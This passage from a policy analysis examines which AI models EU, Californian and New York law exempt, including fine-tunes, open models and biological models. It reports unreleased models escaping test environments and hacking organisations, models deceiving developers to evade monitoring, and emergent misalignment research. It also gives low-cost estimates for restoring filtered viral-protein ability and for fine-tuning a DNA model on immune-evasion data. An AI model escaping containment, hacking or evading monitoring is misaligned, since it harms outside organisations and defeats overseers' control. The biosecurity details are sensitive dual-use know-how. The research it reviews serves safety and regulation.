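Britain may have to close this gap. When Britain and the EU agreed in May 2025 to work towards linking their emissions trading systems, they expected British rules to stay in line with the relevant EU ones. If that includes the EU's monitoring rules, British power stations will have to show that their wood meets the RED criteria or pay for its CO2. Drax would probably face more paperwork but little extra cost, since nearly all its wood already has certificates that EU regulators accept. Its American wood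 would also need evidence about the area it comes from.

The link would not automatically give Drax a buyer for stored CO2 either. The Commission's proposal covers only removals inside the EU, so British removals would qualify only if the UK and the EU agreed to include them.

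## Finding the AI models that the law leaves out by definition

The European Union, California and New York all have laws on the most capable AI models, and each law's definitions determine which models it covers. A model outside the definitions is usually exempt, whatever harm it could do. The four questions about burning wood apply here too, but the item to look for in another account is a duty, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, instead of a tonne of carbon.

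The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name, called the provider, must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

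Most of the exact limits come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In July 2026, legislators amended the EU AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed several definitions but kept the one for general-purpose models. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an overview by the law firm Mayer Brown from the same month, gives the same compute threshold as the 2025 guidelines.

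The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote to follow California's law, takes effect in January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws require developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, but these two stand until Congress or a court acts.

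The table lists the main exemptions. FLOP are the arithmetic operations used in training, and 10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros.

| Exempt category | Words that exempt it | Stated reason | Does another party carry the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: small models, and models with other kinds of output | 10²³ FLOP or less, or unable to "generate language", or images or video from text | Such models rarely perform a wide range of tasks | No |
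| EU: general-purpose models of 10²⁵ FLOP or less (risk duties only) | Only larger ones are "presumed to have high-impact capabilities" | Compute indicates capability | No, but the Commission can designate a model |
| EU: most fine-tunes by other companies | Compute not "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model" | Smaller changes should not alter a model significantly | The original developer, for the original model |
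| EU: free open models without systemic risk (some duties) | "released under a free and open-source licence" | Innovation, and openness already provides transparency | Partly: the developer must publish some of the information |
| EU: models in research and testing | "research, testing and development" | Protecting research and innovation | No, until the developer markets the model |
| California and New York: narrow models | Not "designed for generality of output" | None specific to narrow models | No |
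| California and New York: models of 10²⁶ operations or less | Too little compute to be a "frontier model" | "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" | No |
| California: fine-tunes by other companies | Only compute that "the person has used, or intends to use" counts | None specific to fine-tunes | The original developer, for the original model |
| California and New York: developers with revenue of $500 million or less (some duties) | Not a "large frontier developer" | As for smaller models | No |

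### The EU's compute thresholds

Developers typically use about 10²³ FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP and then raised it to 10²³, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explained that its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

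The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It allows exceptions to the compute threshold. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech is above the threshold but doesn't count as general-purpose, even though it produces text. An unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if it is below the threshold.

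The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would let the regulator concentrate on fewer models, but it would also release every model between the old and new thresholds from the duty to assess risks.

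Which models the law leaves out also depends on how developers count compute. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The Commission doesn't require the developer to count the compute that went into the larger model. If a developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP on a small model that learns from a model of 10²⁶ FLOP, the count is 10²⁴, plus the compute used to generate any training data that is not public. The small model stays below the systemic-risk threshold however much it has learned from the larger one.

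### A DNA model that passes on size and fails on output

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, an American research non-profit, is a biological AI model that reads and writes DNA sequences. Its largest version has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each letter:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

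That is about 22 times the threshold for a general-purpose model. But Evo 2 generates DNA, and to meet the Commission's test a model must generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason". A DNA sequence is text only in the sense that a computer stores it as the letters A, C, G and T. Evo 2 therefore almost certainly fails the test, and training it with more compute would not change that.

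The Commission gives no example of a biological model. The closest is a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which the Commission places outside the Act because it generates neither language nor pictures and does only a narrow set of tasks. A lawyer could argue that Evo 2 is different because biologists can use it both to predict the effects of mutations and to design new sequences. The exception for versatile models allows that argument, but the weather and chess examples suggest that the Commission means models that work across many subjects.

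The definition also limits what the Commission can do later. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose. If a DNA model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to decide that it was general-purpose before designating it.

### A fine-tune at 0.01 per cent

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new model only by using more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company spends 10²¹ FLOP on fine-tuning a model that took 10²⁵:

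10²¹ / 10²⁵ = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

The threshold is 33 per cent of the original model's training compute, so the company could use over 3,000 times as much compute and still not be a provider. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

The Commission set a relative threshold because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Teaching the same material to a larger model takes more compute, and a fixed limit would penalise whoever chose the larger model. If the company retrains all the parameters, their number cancels out:

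share of compute = new training data / original training data

The rule measures how much material the company added, not what the material teaches. If the original developer used 15 trillion words, 0.01 per cent of that is 1.5 billion words, or about 15,000 books. The trigger would be 5 trillion words. We need experiments, not this ratio, to determine whether 15,000 well-chosen books can make a model dangerous.

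A relative threshold also produces odd results for large models. A company that trains a new language model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, thirty times the general-purpose threshold, has all the basic duties, but it has none of them if it uses the same compute to modify a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for a modification is 3.3 × 10²⁵, which is more than the compute at which the Act presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. And if four companies in a row each added 30 per cent of the original compute, they would more than double the model's total compute without any of them becoming a provider.

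The European Commission accepts that few fine-tunes meet the criterion today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. In its published answers to common questions, it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and presents this as a way to support innovation. Modifiers who do become providers only have to document the modification, though a modifier of a systemic-risk model takes on the full risk duties. Compute is only an indicator. The underlying standard is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could treat a fine-tune that used little compute but changed the model drastically as a new model, if it learned of the change.

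### Open models

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the models. Providers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The exemption has three conditions. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and pass on the model. The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The provider also must not make money from access, either by charging for it directly or by hosting the model only on its own website with paid advertising. A licence that allows only research use does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to ask for permission. The exemption also excludes models that pose systemic risk, which the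 Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Commission reasons partly that an open release already supplies the information that documentation would contain. It accepts that publishing the weights reveals little about the training data, so the duty to summarise that data remains. The same reasoning should apply to test results. Technical documentation has to include the results of the model's evaluation, while the public information only has to cover the model's capabilities, limitations, inputs, outputs and technical requirements. A developer can provide that information without publishing the tests behind it.

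### Models that escape from testing

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that unreleased models had left their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later its competitor Anthropic said its own models had hacked three organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported.

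Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the exemption still applies once a model has broken out. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex (2026) that legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption did cover such a model. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued that nobody could read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that had escaped into the real world. The Commission replied that internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky said this did not give companies enough legal certainty.

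The 2025 guidelines offer some support for the Commission. They treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the company depends on the model to provide a product or service to others. They also say that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and providers have to assess systemic risk throughout that lifecycle. A company that later sells the model would find it hard to argue that the months of testing fell outside the lifecycle. The Commission's case is weaker for a model that the company never releases.

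*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover, among other things, whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

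Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission wins this argument, the exemption will still protect experiments, but developers will be held responsible for failing to contain them.

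California avoided much of this problem by regulating internal use directly. Large developers there must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. But the state defines a reportable incident narrowly. A break-in that injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars in damage would probably not qualify, unless the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring.

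### "Foundation model" and the compute count in California

California regulates "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A DNA model is not designed for general output, so it is exempt however many operations its training takes. Yet the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists help with making a biological weapon among the first dangers.

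From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover the definition of "foundation model", so it could lead to a lower compute threshold while narrow models remained exempt.

The compute count includes fine-tuning and other later training. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for later training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. If a second company does the later training, neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, even though the finished model is the same.

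Someone who uses 10²¹ operations to fine-tune a model trained with more than 10²⁶ is not a frontier developer either. The fine-tuned model probably still counts as a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run, but the person who made it has no duties under the law. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them, which is sensible because there is little guidance.

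In California, frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less do not have to publish a safety framework, but they must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. The law makes no exception for open models, and releasing a model's weights for others to use or alter counts as deploying it.

New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Legislators removed this provision in March 2026, when they adopted California's definition. They kept an exemption for universities doing academic research, which California's law does not have.

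### Negligible, covered elsewhere or simply exempt

The three reasons for a zero in a greenhouse gas inventory also fit the AI exemptions.

The compute thresholds come closest to a finding that the risk is negligible, but they are based on an estimate of size, not a test of the model. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

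Under EU law, a provider that wants to escape the presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP must supply evidence, such as test scores, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk remains. If the Commission agrees to the exemption, the risk duties no longer apply, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Because this exemption requires measurements of the individual model, it is much better founded than one based on category alone.

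Exemptions for narrow models, research, universities and developers with lower revenue are declarations, because no other party takes over the duty and no one has to show that a particular model is harmless. They may be sensible, since most weather models and university experiments probably pose no danger. Biological models are among the models exempted this way.

The exemption for open models relies partly on coverage elsewhere, because the public release replaces some of the documentation. The exemption for fine-tunes relies on it almost entirely, which makes them the closest match to wood burning.

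### Whether the original developer really carries the duty

Just as the country of harvest is supposed to record the carbon lost from wood, the original developer is supposed to have assessed the risks of a model that another company fine-tunes. The Commission nearly states this assumption when it justifies the one-third trigger partly by saying that, for larger modifications, the "original provider cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk". This implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones.

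How far that holds depends on the original model and on who controls its weights.

| Original model | Does its developer have to assess systemic risk? | Can its developer see or stop the fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tuned on the developer's servers | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, weights released | Yes | No, once others have copies |
| 10²⁵ FLOP or less, weights released | No, unless the Commission designates the model | No |
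| Kept off the EU market by its developer | No | Only if it controls the weights |

The assumption is reasonable for the first row, because a developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data, test the result and withdraw access. The Commission says that control of the weights may help determine who has modified the model, so the fine-tune might count as the original developer's own work. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under later guidance from the AI Office, responsibility may depend on who has operational control.

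A developer that releases the weights of a large model can only assess in advance what other people might do with them. After release it still has a legal duty to reduce the risks, but it cannot alter copies on other people's computers. Responsibility is assigned, as it is when emissions from European wood are assigned to the land sector, but the developer does not control how others use the model.

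A fine-tuner is exempt because the original developer is supposed to have assessed the model's systemic risk, but below 10²⁵ FLOP the original developer normally has no duty to do so. Similarly, burning wood counts as zero carbon because the emissions are supposed to be counted where the wood was harvested, even if that country has no climate target.

The duty still applies when the original developer is abroad, because the Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Next Web notes that it will overwhelmingly regulate non-European companies. Foreign providers must normally appoint a representative in the EU. But a foreign developer of a free open model without systemic risk does not need one, so the regulator may have nobody in Europe to ask about a model that thousands of people have fine-tuned.

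If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. This is better than the rule for wood, because no European buyer had to take responsibility for the lost carbon when the United States left the Paris Agreement. But the Commission describes this transfer of responsibility only for companies that build the model into an AI system, so someone who alters the weights and uploads them again without building a product might still have no duties.

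The seller of a finished product may have separate duties under the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment or policing. These rules could cover part of what the fine-tune rule leaves out, but the 2026 amendment postponed them. According to Mayer Brown, they will apply to such uses from December 2027 and to safety components in regulated products from August 2028. They also depend on a product's purpose, so they would not normally apply to a fine-tune that its maker only offers for download.

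Fine-tunes are less well recorded than wood burning, since Drax still has to report the CO2 that is counted as zero. A company that stays below the one-third compute threshold does not have to tell the Commission how much compute it used, what data it added or that the fine-tune exists. California encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models but does not require them to.

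## Testing the exempt AI models against evidence of risk

AI risk has no unit like the tonne of CO2, so researchers measure substitutes for it, such as how often a model gives harmful answers, how well it scores on biology tests, or how far people get in laboratory work with its help. These substitutes don't measure harm directly, but they can show whether a law tends to regulate the more dangerous models.

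### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly even when it uses far less compute than the EU's trigger, which is a third of the original training compute. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it.

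Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. One answer recommended that AI enslave humans, and another suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were harmful, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

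OpenAI has not published how much data it used to train GPT-4o, but a rough comparison with the EU's trigger is possible. Suppose each example was 1,000 words long, which is generous, and the original training used 15 trillion words, as in the earlier illustration:

6,000 × 1,000 = 6 million words

6 million / 15 trillion = 0.0000004, or 0.00004 per cent

The trigger would be 5 trillion words, more than 800,000 times as much.

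A lower compute threshold could not have separated the harmful fine-tune from the harmless ones. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model in much the same way on code without flaws, and a third on the flawed code but with requests that openly asked for it, for example for teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned, although all three copies had roughly the same amount of extra training.

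Other teams have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues report that it occurs in models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and grows with size in most model families. OpenAI's smaller and older models were less affected than GPT-4o. These findings give some support to regulating large models first, but not to ignoring the changes other people make to them.

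Inspecting the training data would not always reveal the problem. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained another model on sequences of numbers generated by a misaligned version of GPT-4.1. They first removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. The second model could still become misaligned, although its training data looked like ordinary numbers.

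These results have limits. The main test used eight questions, and another AI model judged the answers. Betley and colleagues accept that the test may not predict whether a model can cause harm in practice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirm in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment also varies across questions. In one study that mixed good and bad examples, at least 75 per cent of the code had to be insecure before the effect appeared, and a little further training on harmless examples reduced it. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer emails is therefore unlikely to cause this misalignment by accident.

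The EU's exemption rests on the idea that the original developer can foresee what small modifications will do. Emergent misalignment counts against this, since the first results surprised even researchers in the field. Prediction may improve, as Zhang and colleagues found that activity inside a model before fine-tuning could help predict its scores on individual questions afterwards. But a developer that has released its weights does not know which data other people will use to fine-tune the model.

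The evidence is against using a share of compute to decide whether fine-tuning has changed a model in ways that matter, but evidence on actual harm is missing. Nobody appears to have measured how many exempt fine-tunes behave this way, and most are probably as safe as the models they came from.

### Testing an open model at its worst

If the original developer is to be held responsible for what others do with an open-weight model, it has to test more than the version it releases. OpenAI did this before it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the larger model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but unable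 to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. It could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

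Earlier research repeatedly found that further training can weaken the safeguards in open models, so a developer that tests only the released version learns little about what people can do with it. OpenAI's test shows that a developer with enough money and staff can assess the derivatives of its model in advance. The exemption for fine-tuners is based on the assumption that developers can do this.

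The result is weaker evidence that open models in general are safe, because OpenAI assessed its own product and the result applies to one model from 2025. By then, OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so an open model would not have needed to improve much to reach that level.

The company also gave weight to how much gpt-oss added to what other open models could already do, and found the addition small. Wallace and colleagues had not trained the competing models further, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated the difference. But if every developer measures its new model against the last open one, small additions can add up to a large increase that no single assessment would show.

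### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open model from the start. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's data sets, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the reduction.

Stricter filters do more. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, and the resulting model did worse on questions about dangerous biology. Further training on up to 305 million tokens restored the ability. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for this further training would cost less than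 $100. They still count strict filtering among the most durable protections for open models, because other protections are far easier to undo.

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then tested data filtering in biological models. They trained protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some models on the full data set and others on versions without viral proteins. Removing all the viral proteins cut the data by only 0.9 per cent.

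Filtering mainly affected performance on viral proteins. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much on viral ones. A developer could therefore use filtering to protect the public without making a model much less useful for most research.

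But further training restored even the largest model's overall performance on viral proteins for under $80 of computing time. That figure excludes the cost of finding suitable data. Computing costs also rise with model size, so filtering may be a more serious obstacle in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design. They stress that they measured ability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

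The table compares the extra training in these experiments with the EU's one-third trigger. For the insecure code it uses the sizes assumed above.

| Experiment | Extra training | Original training | Share | The trigger is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | 6 million words | 15 trillion words | 0.00004% | 830,000 times |
| Restoring filtered knowledge (*Deep Ignorance*) | 305 million tokens | 550 billion tokens | 0.06% | 600 times |
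| Restoring ability with viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 1.3 billion tokens | 315 billion tokens | 0.4% | 80 times |

The two filtered models are research models trained with about 2 × 10²² and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both are below the EU's size threshold for general-purpose models, so the trigger would not apply to them in practice. Still, the comparison shows that someone can undo a developer's main precaution with a small fraction of the training needed to make them responsible for the resulting model.

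### Counting the open derivatives

Very many models fall under the exemption. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded derivatives spread over several generations, because people fine-tune models that are already fine-tunes. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with about 3 million recorded links between parent models and their derivatives.

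Many of these derivatives change very little. Some only compress the original to run on a smaller computer, and others combine two existing models. But people do use them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face to fine-tuned models, 16 per cent to models given further general training, and 4 per cent to compressed models. Some of these models presumably come from the original developers, who would remain responsible for them.

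The only public record of most derivatives is the model card, a page on which the uploader describes the model. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 per cent of the models, which leaves about 610,000 without one. Half of the cards had fewer than 240 words. Derivatives tended to have shorter cards than their parents, with more template and automatically generated text, so there is generally less information about models further from the developer who is supposed to have assessed them.

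A model card also does not prove that anyone tested the model. Nobody appears to have counted how many derivatives on Hugging Face have been tested for dangerous abilities, by their makers or anyone else.

The evidence for open derivatives is mostly missing. OpenAI's test supports leaving the derivatives of one model to its original developer. It does not cover derivatives of models whose developers never ran such a test, so an exemption for those derivatives has no assessment to rely on.

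### Which biological tools cause concern

The EU, California and New York exempt most biological AI models by type, which is justified only if those models pose little danger as a group.

The most direct evidence comes from the Global Risk Index by RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British one. It assessed 57 state-of-the-art biological tools for abilities that someone could misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results:

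| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red (high concern) | 13 | 23% |
| Amber (needs individual assessment) | 15 | 26% |
| Neither | 29 | 51% |

Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study with the same 23 per cent figure, evidently this one, and adds that 61.5 per cent of the high-risk tools, which would be eight of the 13, were fully open source.

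The index covers only leading tools, so it does not show that 23 per cent of all biological models are dangerous. It also rates how much a tool could contribute to misuse, not how likely misuse is. About half of even the most advanced tools raised no particular concern, so a law that regulated all of them would burden many harmless projects. But a blanket exemption also covers the 13 tools that worried the assessors most.

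The number of tools is growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

### Safeguards on biological models

Few developers voluntarily test and protect their models, though doing so would make the exemption less important. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the American research group Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It includes the leading general language models because people also use them for biology.

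| Practice documented by the developer | Share of all models |
|---|---|
| Any safeguard | 3.2% |
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | 2.3% |

The leading general models account for much of even these small numbers. About 95 per cent of them have safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models. They also make up 68 per cent of the models whose developers reported tests of dangerous abilities. Developers reported such tests for only about nine of the other models, out of well over a thousand.

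This pattern matches the law, which puts duties on the largest general models and almost none on biological ones, but the match does not prove that the law caused the pattern. The developers of general models are mostly large companies with safety teams, while universities build most biological models. Several companies also began testing before any law required it.

The figures have some weaknesses. AI tools extracted most of the data from published papers, although people checked every reported safeguard. Some developers may have tested their models without publishing the results. Many models need no safeguards. A tool for designing ordinary drug molecules, for example, may have no obvious dangerous use. Missing safeguards are a much bigger problem in Red tools than in the others.

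Epoch AI lists Evo 2, the DNA model that falls outside both the EU and the Californian definitions, among the few specialised models whose developers carried out risk checks before release. The developers also kept viruses that infect human cells out of its training data. This made the model worse at predicting features of human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. The precaution may be less durable now that anyone can download the weights, given what Maiwald and colleagues found.

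Epoch AI's survey includes 253 fine-tunes, about one in five of its models, and 58 of these build on ESM-2, a family of protein models. They are exempt both as biological models and as fine-tunes, but neither exemption helps much in finding out who has assessed them.

### Compute as a guide to biological risk

How well compute indicates the capability and risk of biological tools is an open question, according to *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* by GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy. Epoch AI thinks the quality and supply of data limit biological models more than compute does, perhaps especially for abilities related to misuse.

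Size still matters to some extent. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, larger unfiltered models were better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. But all the models they trained fell below the lowest threshold in the EU's rules.

Where Epoch AI could find figures, biological models had used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP, at most a hundredth of the threshold in California and New York. The compute thresholds in those states will therefore not identify any dangerous biological model in the survey.

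### From designed sequences to working viruses

Biological models can now design things that work outside the computer. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers used Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, to generate new genes. Evo had learned that genes with related functions sit near each other in bacteria, so it could use the surrounding DNA as a guide to what a new gene should do.

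King and colleagues used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of them worked in laboratory tests, according to *Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management*, a review of bacteriophages as a crop treatment. Some were fitter than natural ones. These viruses do not infect people, and doctors and farmers could use them against harmful bacteria. But the experiment refutes one argument for the exemption, that models which write only DNA cannot yet design a working virus.

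It does not show that such a model could design a human pathogen on request. *From prompts to genomes* points out that a genome must do much more than look plausible. It must copy itself, and a virus must also fit the cells of its host. The more a design differs from anything in nature, the less researchers can infer about it from known examples, so they have to test it in a laboratory.

The need for laboratory work is the main reason to think present risks are lower than the design results suggest. Misusing a design requires equipment, materials and practical skill that no model supplies. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, lists these among the barriers that still matter, but judges that they are weakening.

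### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on practical skill is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

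| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups did not differ significantly in the main result or on any single task, but participants with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

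The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology tests do not translate directly into laboratory skill. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help, because only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models are also more than a year old. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the wider research, says controlled studies and new tests suggest that AI can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, though it calls for larger studies to confirm this.

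The trial also provides little evidence about the exempt models, because it tested general ones. Novices who struggle to keep cells alive would gain nothing from a better protein design. GovAI is concerned that biological tools could let people who already have the skills do something more dangerous than was possible before. Testing this would require experienced scientists and would be much harder to do safely. No public trial of this kind seems to exist.

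### General models that run biological tools

The line between general and biological models is also becoming harder to draw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, described in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) how general models can help people use specialised ones. In recent tests, AI agents could already choose a suitable biological tool and carry out the first steps of running it. This weakens the argument that specialised tools are safe because only experts can operate them.

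The EU's definition of a general-purpose model classifies models by the kind of output they produce, so it normally includes the language model behind such an agent but not the biological tool that the agent runs. An agent can combine both kinds of output in one task. If an agent uses an exempt model's output, the agent's developer may have to assess the combination, but the exempt model's developer still has no duty to assess its part.

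The evidence contradicts exempting biological models as a group. The Red tools are exempt despite their dangerous abilities, and neither type of output nor amount of compute distinguishes them from the other tools. The same index supports leaving many individual tools unregulated. Evidence that the need for laboratory skill limits misuse is a reason to expect less harm from biological models for now, but it applies equally to the general models that the law already regulates, so it cannot justify treating biological models differently.

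## Choosing a rule for AI models that are now exempt

An exemption for all biological models includes the few that worry assessors. Legislators have several ways to regulate those few without burdening the many others, and one case shows how the options differ.

Suppose a university laboratory downloads an open DNA model the size of Evo 2. It fine-tunes the model on influenza genomes and its own measurements of which mutations help the virus avoid antibodies. Vaccine designers could use the result, and so could someone who wanted a virus that vaccines don't stop. If the lab adds 500 million letters of DNA, the usual rule of thumb gives:

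6 × 40 billion × 500 million = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 0.005 per cent of the original training and might cost a few hundred dollars in rented computing. The lab then publishes a paper and uploads the weights to Hugging Face. Current definitions in the EU, California and New York almost certainly leave the model out.

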